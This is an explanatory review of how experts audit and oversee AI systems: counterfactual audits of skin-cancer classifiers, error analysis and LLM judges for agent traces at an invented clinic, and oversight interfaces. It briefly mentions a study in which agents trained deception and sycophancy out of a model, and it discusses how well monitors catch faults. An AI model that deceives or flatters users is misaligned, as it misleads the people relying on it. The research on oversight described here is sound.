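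*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) shows that reading the charts correctly may not be enough either. The researchers trained image models to rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but is not a sound reason for the decision. They tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal it: heat maps, scores for human-named concepts, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None worked reliably if the user did not already know which shortcut to look for. The explanations did worst with shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

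A builder can collect blurred images and measure how blur affects the predictions, but only if they think to test for it. A domain expert may know what to test, such as the timing of blood tests in the kidney models. If the expert doesn't suspect a problem either, they first need a tool that makes the pattern visible.

### Auditing skin-cancer classifiers with counterfactual images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, built such a tool and audited five classifiers that sort pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Two were publicly available smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the fifth was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on a set of pictures that had not been available when the classifiers were trained.

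The tool makes counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. Suppose a classifier labels a mole malignant, but labels it benign once the mole is paler and the surrounding skin has fewer brown spots. If the tool has changed only features that affect the label, the classifier must respond to both the mole's colour and the spots.

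A neural network called a generator alters the pictures. It receives a picture and a target score, such as 0.95 for "almost certainly malignant", and it is trained to meet three conditions. The altered picture must look real, which is checked by a second network trained to tell altered pictures from genuine ones. The classifier must give the altered picture the target score. The generator must also be able to turn the altered picture back into something close to the original. Without this last condition, it could replace a harmless mole with a picture of somebody else's cancer, and comparing the two pictures would not show which difference changed the score.

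An earlier version of the method could also change details that had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues traced this to the second network, which compared altered pictures only with real ones that the classifier had given a particular score. Training therefore rewarded the generator for copying anything common in those real pictures, whether or not the classifier used it. They changed the second network to compare altered pictures with all the real ones.

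The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. For every original picture, a generator made two versions of the lesion, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, prevents a side effect of the generator from looking like a clue, because both versions should share it.

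Two dermatologists with six years' experience each then examined the pairs. They first rejected pictures with visible flaws, which left 192 originals, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. They worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it had classified as malignant. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed.

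At first the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. Once each had finished 100 pairs, the researchers grouped similar descriptions, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry in a list. The dermatologists could then choose from the list or add something new. The researchers recorded how often each feature appeared and whether it was stronger in the benign or the malignant versions.

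| Feature that changed | Usual effect on the classifiers | Is it a sound reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermatoscope images, which it had never trained on | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, mainly for the competition-style classifier | Yes, a known sign of melanoma |
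| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Debatable; they may reflect age or past exposure to the sun |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | More benign in dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | Debatable; it may suggest where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker picture | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly not; it probably reflects lighting or camera settings |
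| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | No, whether the cause is skin tone or poor lighting |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, so the models had learned some of what dermatologists look for. They had also learned patterns that could fail in a different clinic. A heat map would probably not have revealed the effect of a pink tint, because heat maps highlight regions and the tint covers the whole picture.

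The researchers then tested the dermatologists' observation about colour by shifting the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope images, changing nothing else, and rerunning the classifiers. One classifier scored pinker images as more benign and another scored them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. A builder's test thus confirmed the experts' suspicion on far more images than two people could examine.

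Most of the other features are harder to check in this way. No reliable method existed for adding or removing an irregular pigment pattern without altering anything else. The counterfactual images also did not separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit could not show which one led the classifiers to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of malignancy. A builder would need to know this before choosing a repair, because new camera instructions would not help if the classifier responds to skin tone itself.

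The audit also gives a reason not to judge a model's quality by its agreement with experts. One of the phone apps matched the dermatologists' judgments of which version looked more malignant better than any other classifier did, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions. A model's output can match an expert's general impression of a lesion and still be wrong about whether the lesion is cancer.

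### Wider panels and workplace inspectors

Lang and colleagues (2024) at Google used a similar method with a broader group of experts. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a generator called StylEx and its use on eight prediction tasks with eye photographs and chest X-rays. StylEx finds the visual features that affect a classifier most and changes them one at a time, making each stronger or weaker across many pictures. The dermatologists in the skin audit, by contrast, often had to separate several changes in one pair of pictures.

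The researchers showed these pictures to a panel of physicians and experts from other disciplines. Many of the features were familiar medical signs, such as an enlarged heart. But one classifier, which predicted low levels of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) from photographs of the eye, responded to eye make-up. An eye specialist can easily recognise make-up, but explaining its link to a blood test may require someone who knows which groups wear it and which are more often anaemic. The panel's explanations were hypotheses for further research, so the study does not establish why each link exists.

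Experts can audit a model without a generator. In Hoogland and colleagues (2021), transport inspectors helped data scientists characterise and reduce a model's high-confidence errors, the cases in which the model was nearly certain but wrong. These errors are worth an expert's time because many organisations send only uncertain predictions to a person, so no one checks the confident mistakes. An inspector may recognise something that a group of these mistakes has in common, which the data scientists can then use to add an input, correct a label or write a rule.

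This kind of audit starts from known errors, while the skin audit started from whatever changed the classifiers' answers. Starting from errors leads more directly to a repair, but it can find only errors that somebody has already labelled. Counterfactual images can show that a model reached its answer for a bad reason even when the answer is right, as it was for much of the pneumonia data.

### Why experts notice more in an audit

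The experts had different tasks in the two settings. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had to diagnose a patient, and an odd explanation was one piece of information to consider along with symptoms and laboratory results. The dermatologists in the audit were describing differences rather than diagnosing a patient, so they had reason to record a pink tint even though it would be irrelevant to treatment.

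The contrast comes from how much each expert saw in total, not from the time spent on each picture. Jin and colleagues allowed 30 to 40 minutes for 25 scans, or about a minute and a half each. The dermatologists worked at the same pace, taking about 30 minutes for 20 pairs. The trial in Pakistan allowed more than 12 minutes per case, and the physicians still followed bad advice. At the dermatologists' pace, 960 pairs would take each of them about 24 hours, and they would see the same few patterns repeatedly. A neurosurgeon who read all 25 scans met only three mistakes by the AI, too few to reveal what they had in common.

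Contrast also makes a pattern easier to see. A counterfactual pair shows what the model does with a different picture, which someone looking at a heat map has to imagine. This works with text too. At the invented clinic, an engineer could take the note about the patient who had started tablets two weeks ago, change "two weeks" to "two years", and show the nurse both bookings. If both are for twelve weeks, she can see, without reading a trace, that the assistant ignores how long the patient has been on treatment.

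Finally, an auditor usually works with people who can test the model. The dermatologists could report that a picture looked pinker and leave the researchers to test the tint's effect on thousands of others. A physician on a busy ward who feels uneasy about a prediction can override it, but usually can't rerun the model with one detail changed, so the fault remains for the next patient.

These reasons are plausible, but none of the experiments here has tested them against one another. Researchers also measured success differently in the two settings. In the trials, they knew which advice was wrong and could count the errors it caused. In the skin audit, they had not planted the features, so nobody knows how many the dermatologists missed. For a fairer comparison, researchers could hide a known shortcut in a classifier and randomly assign dermatologists to use the classifier for diagnosis,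 examine heat maps or compare counterfactual pairs, then count how many in each group named the shortcut.

### From the experiment to the workplace

Vignette studies show that bad advice can mislead experts, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens at work. Researchers have to include many errors to get a measurable effect in a short session, and a deployed model may be wrong much less often. Jabbour and colleagues found that, without explanations, good advice raised accuracy by 2.9 points and biased advice lowered it by 11.3. If these effects carried over to a hospital, such advice would lower overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of it came from the biased model. A hospital could therefore see accuracy improve on average while a fault repeatedly harmed one group of patients.

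Rare errors might also be harder to catch, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Other working conditions could make errors easier to catch. A doctor on a ward can re-examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for another test, and may take more care with a real patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Such studies also end within hours, whereas a clinician who uses the same model for a year may learn where it fails.

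Small audits have different limitations. Two dermatologists can show that a classifier responds to a pink tint, but other experts might notice other features, and a model may use patterns that no profession has a name for. DeGrave and colleagues counted how often features changed in their counterfactual images, not how often those features caused a wrong diagnosis. They also did not repair the classifiers and test them again, so their study does not show whether removing the effect of colour would reduce the number of missed cancers.

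Nearly all of these experiments concern medical diagnosis, and the audits with counterfactual images examined classifiers that each make a single prediction. These results are therefore a weaker guide to how well people check an agent's traces.

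## Reviewing outputs with a domain expert, and testing whether a model can do it

An agent can go wrong at many steps, so checking its work usually means reading what it did. Teams that build products on language models organise this reading as error analysis. It takes an expert's time, so teams would like a language model to do it instead. They have to compare the model's verdicts with an expert's to find out whether it is good enough.

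### From notes to failure modes

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe the method they teach to product teams ("evals" are tests of an AI system's outputs). A team first gathers traces that represent how people use the product, or generates artificial ones if it has no data yet. A domain expert then reads them and writes free-form notes about what went wrong. Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes later ones. At the clinic, the wrong protocol page led to a wrong interval, a wrong booking and a wrong confirmation, so a reviewer who noted all four would count one fault four times.

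The team then groups similar notes into failure modes and counts the traces in each, optionally with a language model's help. The expert keeps reading until further traces reveal no new failure modes and don't change the existing ones. The team writes automatic checks last, so that they test for failures that actually occur. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the criteria before looking at any data.

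In the September 2026 version of the guide, an AI agent picks a varied first set of traces, and the expert annotates at least 30 of them alone. The agent then searches the remaining traces for likely examples of the failures the expert described, and the expert accepts or rejects each suggestion. The guide suggests a pool of about 100 varied traces. Starting alone may protect the expert's judgement, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues want clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

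Husain and Shankar call error analysis the most important activity in evals. They teach and sell the method, and their claim is not the result of a trial that compared teams with and without it. Still, most participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* described having evidence of a fault but no idea what to repair, and error analysis addresses that problem. A note such as "searched for the wrong kind of patient" points to a particular step, unlike an average score.

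### A hundred traces from the clinic

Suppose the invented clinic's assistant makes 2,000 bookings a month. A physician reads a random sample of 100 traces and finds a failure in 17 of them.

| Failure mode | Traces | Example of a note | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient handled as stable | 7 | "Started tablets two weeks ago, review in twelve" | Code compares the date of diagnosis with the interval |
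| Review comes before the test result | 4 | "Blood test is a week after the appointment" | A language model finds the test in the note, and code compares the dates |
| Doctor's instruction ignored | 3 | "Note asks for the same doctor again" | An LLM judge compares the note with the booking |
| Confirmation differs from the calendar | 2 | "Message gives the wrong time" | Code compares the two times |
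| Urgent message not passed to staff | 1 | "Patient mentions chest pain" | An LLM judge reads the message |
| Booking for the wrong patient | 0 | | Code compares patient numbers |
| No failure | 83 | | |

The team can use the counts to decide where to start, but it also has to consider how serious each failure is. One patient with chest pain whom nobody called back may matter more than seven late reviews. The counts are also imprecise. Seven failures in 100 traces are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and four failures with about 2% to 10%, so the second failure mode could be the more common one. After each repair, the physician should read some new traces, because noting only the first failure in each trace can hide a later one.

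The physician found no booking for the wrong patient, but the fault could still exist. Suppose it affects a share *p* of all bookings. A random trace then has a chance of 1 − *p* of being free of it, and 100 traces have a chance of (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ of all being free of it. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

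If 3% of bookings were for the wrong patient, about one sample in 20 would contain none, so the clinic can't rule out about 60 such bookings a month. The highest rate that a clean sample can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of traces in it. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the physician would have to read about 3,000 traces without finding a case, which is more than the assistant produces in a month. For a rare and dangerous fault, it makes more sense to have code check every booking.

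All of these calculations assume a random sample. An agent that looks for traces resembling known failures will select a higher proportion of failures than a random sample would, so its selection can show which failures exist but not how common they are. The clinic could use an agent to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate their frequency.

### One expert in charge, or several

Husain and Shankar recommend that ideally one person, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", does the annotating. Another entry in the AI Evals FAQ, *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), suggests that engineers and product managers start together, because engineers notice failed searches and tool errors while product managers notice confusing answers and missing features. Over time, a domain expert or a product manager who understands users' needs should take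 charge. This person should ask "Has an appointment been made?" and leave engineers to check whether the tool call succeeded.

A single reviewer can settle a label without a meeting, and everyone knows whose standard applies. Using one reviewer works well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a confirmation matches the calendar.

The arrangement is riskier when competent experts disagree, as physicians can about follow-up intervals. If the clinic's reviewer prefers two weeks, she may mark every three-week booking as a failure. Engineers who adjust the assistant to match her labels will then build her preference into it, and the falling failure rate will look like progress.

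A second reader can also catch simple mistakes. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because one person had misread the proposal.

The clinic could keep one physician in charge and ask a colleague to label 20 or 30 of the same traces without seeing the first set of labels. Where the labels differ, the physician in charge can correct a mistake, write a clearer rule or decide that both answers are acceptable. This takes the colleague a few hours at most, and the physician may welcome sharing the work because reading traces is tiring.

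### Why the criteria change during the reading

Reviewers can also disagree with their own earlier labels, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They observed it while nine people used EvalGen, their tool for writing automatic checks. The participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, start-up executives and consultants who had all built on language models. They had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that extracts well-known names, such as those of people and companies, from tweets.

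Most participants first had a language model suggest criteria, which they could edit. The model then wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the version of each check that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

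Even a criterion that all the participants shared was ambiguous. They all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the company should not appear at all, while another wanted "Nike" to appear without the symbol. Both got the same code, which searched for the symbol and so matched only the second person's marks. Marking more outputs would not have helped the first person, because every version of the check used the same interpretation of the criterion.

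A rubric written beforehand therefore misses failures its author didn't imagine and leaves some borderline cases unsettled. At the clinic, the physician may notice that "book new patients within three weeks" is ambiguous only on seeing a patient who was diagnosed a year ago but started tablets last week. Two participants marked some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another, who hadn't done this, told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

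Changing a standard can make it worse. Shankar and colleagues noticed that participants reinterpreted criteria to fit what the model did, and a reviewer who has read forty late bookings may start to find them normal. The physician can guard against this by recording each change and the reason for it, and by keeping rules such as the two-month maximum fixed unless the guideline changes. She also has to relabel earlier traces whenever a definition changes. Otherwise, the number of failures may fall after a repair only because she has become more lenient.

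The study is small, and all the participants were developers working on a low-stakes task, so it offers no direct evidence about physicians or lawyers. The researchers point out that teachers often revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work, which suggests the problem is not limited to developers. They also argue that criteria may never settle completely, since a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. In a later guide, Shreya Shankar and Husain tell reviewers to stop when new traces no longer change the list of failure modes. The two positions are compatible if a team treats its list as finished for one version of the product and reviews new traces after a major change.

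A separate test in the same paper supports having a person choose the criteria. A fully automated tool wrote nine checks for product descriptions, which together caught 49% of the bad ones. With criteria chosen by a person, EvalGen caught 73% with four checks. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting facts from transcripts of doctor-patient calls, involving a person reduced the number of checks from five to three but did not improve their accuracy.

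### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge could grade every booking the clinic makes, but it would make some mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of bad bookings that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good bookings that it passes. If *t* is the true failure rate, the judge flags some bad bookings correctly and some good ones by mistake:

flagged rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

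Rearranging this gives the true failure rate:

*t* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 20% of bookings. The true failure rate is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%.

| Of 2,000 bookings | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 229 | 57 | 286 |
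| Good | 171 | 1,543 | 1,714 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

More than 40% of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes 90% of good bookings, because good bookings are much more common than bad ones.

The correction can also raise the estimate. On the doctors' calls, EvalGen's checks caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, so they would have flagged about 15 of the 84 outputs (18%). The researchers had marked 27 as bad (32%). If a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, it flags good and bad outputs equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

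Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity also requires an expert's labels. Suppose the physician labels 100 traces, including enough known failures to make 20 bad and 80 good. The judge flags 16 of the bad traces, for a sensitivity of 0.80, and passes 72 of the good ones, for a specificity of 0.90. But with only 80 good traces, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.95. If nothing else changed, the corrected failure rate would then range from about 2% to 20%. The clinic would need several hundred labelled traces to distinguish a real improvement from an error in its estimate of the judge's accuracy.

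Developers should keep some of those labels out of the judge's design. They often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with the expert, as the team building the teaching chatbot did, and the judge will then look more accurate on those examples than on new ones. The error rates also go out of date. If engineers repair the search, the remaining failures may be subtler and the judge may catch them less often, so using the old sensitivity would make the repair look better than it is.

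### How well LLM judges agree with experts

The formula treats the expert's labels as correct, but experts disagree too, so a fair test of a judge compares how often it agrees with experts to how often they agree with one another. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions from their own field, such as how to manage a disease through diet, each expert chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5-turbo and explained the choice. GPT-4 did the same.

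| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. The judge's agreement with the psychologists was closer to that than to 100%, but so was the psychologists' agreement with one another. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert added four points in each field, but with 25 questions that is a difference of one question, which could easily be chance.

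The explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian objected to an answer that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for being detailed. The experts liked detail only when it helped the client, and one psychologist worried that too much information could make an anxious reader more anxious.

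GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages are out of date. The same kind of mistake is still worth testing for, because a judge that rewards thoroughness could pass a long, well-organised answer that contains one dangerous sentence.

Judging research proposals is still hard for much newer models. For the benchmark *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

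With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The comparison also favours the humans. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% afterwards when they felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, which raised agreement to 77%. The models had no discussion partner. The result therefore shows that models don't match the view researchers reach after discussing a proposal, but a single researcher's first impression may be little better than the models'.

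Nobody yet knows whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research either. Models can do far better when an experiment can show which ideas work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to train ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, out of a smaller model. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

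The agents could try a method, score it on a public benchmark and try again. People had to build those benchmarks first, which meant deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy. An agent at the clinic could work the same way on the "new patient handled as stable" failure once a physician had labelled enough examples to test each repair. It would have no such benchmark for the choice between two weeks and three until the clinic settled its policy.

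### Diagnosing agents' traces automatically

A judge only has to decide whether a booking is bad, but troubleshooting also requires finding the step that went wrong. TRAIL, a benchmark from May 2025, tests whether models can locate the errors in an agent's trace. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) cites a best score of 11%. That figure is a poor guide to current models, which are much better at long technical tasks, but it explains why researchers began looking for other approaches.

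Manglik and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built a system that compares many traces instead of diagnosing one at a time. Scout agents read a small sample and propose explanations for the failures. Investigator agents each test one explanation against every trace and report how often it holds. A coordinating agent collects the confirmed findings in a report that cites the traces that support each one.

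On a difficult academic exam in which the model could write code, 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used code came from code that ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. In 19 of these runs, the model cross-checked its work but never noticed the mistake because it tested only whether its calculations were consistent with each other. An engineer who read a few traces might have suspected this pattern but could not have said how common it was.

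The researchers then tested whether the reports helped people repair an agent. The participants were professional software engineers who build agents, so they were experts in the system rather than in the work it did. In the first study, 12 engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half received a report from the Insights Generator and half received one from a simpler group of AI agents, but they weren't told which they had. In the second study, 16 engineers had two hours to improve an agent that carries out long professional tasks based on documents.

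| Tasks completed correctly | Before | After, with the simpler system's report | After, with the Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (6 engineers per group) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Professional tasks (8 engineers per group) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On spreadsheets, the difference between the two reports is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but on the professional tasks, neither group changed the agent's score by much more than a point. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the study compares two particular reports, and one may have been unusually good or bad. Since no group worked without a report, the study can't show how much the engineers would have achieved by reading traces themselves.

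A version without people gives some idea of how much a diagnosis adds. A coding agent repeatedly modified a spreadsheet agent that initially scored 41% to 44%. The spreadsheet agent reached 78% when the coding agent had no traces or report, and 84% when it had reports from the Insights Generator. Most of the gain therefore came from the coding agent's own attempts, although it could keep the best version only because the spreadsheets had known correct answers.

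Experts had trouble judging the findings by reading them. Twelve raters scored the individual findings in one report from each system, and the averages were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. Agreement among the raters was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM judge that compared whole reports clearly preferred the Insights Generator's, which is consistent with the engineers' results on spreadsheets. That is some evidence for trusting the judge, and a reason not to treat any expert rating as the truth. Manglik and colleagues reasonably conclude that the best test of a diagnosis is whether a repair based on it works.

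Many teams can afford this analysis. A run on the spreadsheet or exam traces took about 48 minutes and cost $44 on average, and an open-weight model could do the job for $8 to $18. People who want to read traces themselves can also do so faster with a better interface, as eight users did in a test of *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026).

The clinic could use a similar system to discover that late reviews usually follow a search containing the words "on treatment". But the system would need labels showing which reviews were late. Without labels for success and failure, it can still find patterns, and it might compare bookings with the published guideline, but it can't identify which of the clinic's unwritten expectations the assistant has broken.

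### Which labels the expert still has to supply

An agent can now select traces, group an expert's notes, write checks, search a month of bookings for each pattern and try out repairs. Code can check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the confirmation matches the calendar, and needs no expert once someone has written the rule correctly. The physician's labels remain the reference for bookings that look plausible but may be wrong. She doesn't have to read many of these bookings, as long as she includes some that the judge passed.

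Suppose the judge flags 400 of the month's 2,000 bookings. The physician reads a random 50 of these and a random 50 of the other 1,600, mixed together so that she doesn't know the judge's verdicts. She finds that 28 of the 50 flagged bookings are bad, as are two of the 50 unflagged ones. This suggests 400 × 28/50 = 224 bad bookings that the judge flagged and 1,600 × 2/50 = 64 that it passed, or 288 in total. The estimated failure rate is 14.4%. This estimate comes from this month's labels, so it doesn't depend on the judge's old error rates.

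The weak point of the estimate is the second group, the bookings that the judge passed. The estimate would have been 11% if the physician had found no bad bookings there, and 18% if she had found four. If she has time to read more, she should therefore read more bookings from this group. The two failures she found there also deserve the closest look, because they may belong to a failure mode that nobody has named yet.

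## User studies of interfaces for shared oversight

The clinic's physician can recognise a bad booking, but she depends on an engineer to trace the fault and repair it. In the 1970s, a program called TEIRESIAS let physicians do much of this work themselves for MYCIN, a system that identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN used rules that people wrote by hand, each linking conditions to a conclusion and a degree of certainty. A simplified rule might be that if the patient has serious burns and the bacteria are rod-shaped, there is some evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

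Clinicians who suspected an error in MYCIN had difficulty tracing the rules responsible, according to *Advanced Information Systems*, a university course page. TEIRESIAS let a physician find and correct such errors without a programmer. The physician could ask which rules had produced a conclusion, read them in English and work backwards to one that was wrong or missing, then type a correction in a restricted form of English. TEIRESIAS translated the correction into MYCIN's format, checked whether it lacked a condition that similar rules usually had, and reran the case to test the repair. Davis demonstrates the dialogue with an example in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*. The example shows that the approach could work, but not how often physicians' corrections improved MYCIN.

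Physicians could repair MYCIN because each piece of its knowledge was a separate statement in medical language. A neural network's knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights. No single weight has a medical meaning, and changing one to correct a single case may alter the answers to many others. Readable models still allow some direct repair, as with the adjustable asthma weight in the pneumonia project. Physicians can also read and edit the prompts and protocol pages of products built on language models. But they can't look up how an edit will affect the model's answers, so they have to test it on many cases and compare the results. Newer tools therefore mostly help people examine what a model does.

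### Tools for examining a model as a team

Cabrera and colleagues designed Zeno in response to interviews with 18 practitioners. Besides the complaints that teams could not reproduce, 14 practitioners described trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. Ten already built special test sets for behaviour they cared about, but none used standard software for this, mainly because the available tools didn't fit their data or models. One team had an internal website where any colleague could enter an input and the output they expected. The team tested every new model on these examples.

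Zeno offers something similar for many kinds of model. An engineer first connects the model and data with short pieces of code. Anyone can then use a web page that shows individual examples, the model's outputs and charts of the data's properties. Users can filter the examples, see how accurate the model is on those that remain, and save the filter as a named subset, which practitioners call a slice.

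Suppose a customer complains that a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding her. An engineer listens to her recording, notices that it is quiet and writes a function that measures the loudness of every recording in the test data. The team finds that the model makes far more mistakes on quiet recordings, saves them as a slice and sets a minimum accuracy of 65%. Zeno then marks in red any later model that scores below this on the slice. This gives the team a repeatable test, even if nobody can reproduce the customer's original problem.

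The clinic could create a slice of patients diagnosed in the past eight weeks and require that none of them wait more than two months. This works only if the data includes the date of diagnosis and somebody has recognised that the date matters. The nurse can recognise that it matters but probably can't add it to the data.

The researchers tested Zeno in four one-hour case studies, each with a participant who built or audited models. One participant was auditing a model that looks for breast cancer in small patches of mammograms. The model was 80% accurate on 6,635 images, but the anonymised data contained little that could explain its mistakes. The participant asked medical imaging researchers what to measure, and they recommended software that calculates medically relevant properties of an image. Using these measurements in Zeno, the participant found that the model did significantly worse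 on dense breast tissue, which radiologists also find harder to read. Many patches also contained no breast, which distorted the overall score.

Another participant, who had a non-technical background, used Zeno to look for bias in a collection of two million AI-generated images and their prompts. A search for "scientist" returned only pictures of men. The participant had previously tested image generators one prompt at a time and could never be sure that a result was more than a coincidence. All four participants found Zeno useful, but the researchers had helped set it up and did not compare it with another tool. They also did not observe a team using it on a released model over months, when a growing set of tests would matter most.

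Teams also lose findings when they move them between programs. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, while managers and designers usually want a web page. In *Symphony*, Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) studied this problem at Apple. One of the nine people they interviewed said, "I am often not invited to the table until things go wrong". The researchers then held design sessions with 31 people from ten teams and built 11 visual components, including a map, a list of examples and a display of near-identical items. Each component works in both notebooks and web pages, so a data scientist can share an analysis without rebuilding it.

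Three teams tried Symphony on their own data for an hour each. A participant from a team that makes software more accessible expected duplicates among its icon images, but believed the team's procedures kept them from appearing in both the training and test data. Symphony revealed many that did. These duplicates would have inflated the model's test score, because the model had been trained on some of the test images. The participant also found a group of test images in a file format that was absent from the training data. Another team, which assembles data sets, confirmed labelling errors it had suspected but been unable to verify.

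These useful discoveries came from people who already worked with data. One member of each team did most of the exploring, and the study did not test whether a manager or designer who received the web page would notice a fault. Even a participant who worked with data sets daily thought one of the more complex charts needed an introduction.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion in Data Science* (Shih, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) presents CellSync, a tool for experts who don't read code. Each time a data scientist changes a table in a notebook, a card appears on the expert's screen with a plain-language summary written by a language model. Below it, a nine-by-nine grid shows some of the old and new values, with the changes in colour. The expert can also view each column's distribution and send comments to the data scientist.

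Ten pairs, each made up of a data scientist and an expert in education or public health, tried CellSync in two-hour online sessions. The researchers put the partners in separate video calls so that they would communicate through the tool. Some experts relied on the summaries and others on the grids. Experts objected when data scientists filled in missing values with guesses. Public health experts, for example, argued against guessing a patient's region because healthcare differs so much between American regions. A model trained on the guesses could have hidden those differences, and its builders might have had no reason to suspect it.

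CellSync helped experts question a data decision before it became part of a model, which is earlier than most troubleshooting begins. Most participants found the screen hard to learn, and the researchers report no comparison with pairs who talked without it. The summaries could also mislead experts. During development, the language model made false claims about what a data set contained after seeing only its name, so the researchers instructed it not to guess. An expert who can't read the code can catch a false summary only by checking the values in the grid.

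### Checking an agent's answers

Overseeing an agent is different because a person has to judge a long chain of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this task, each with 12 people who worked at a large technology company and had experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, can browse websites, run code and handle files. Its interface lists the planned steps, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots.

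In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, collecting every tuna appetiser from a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could watch, interrupt and correct the agent. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 finished attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

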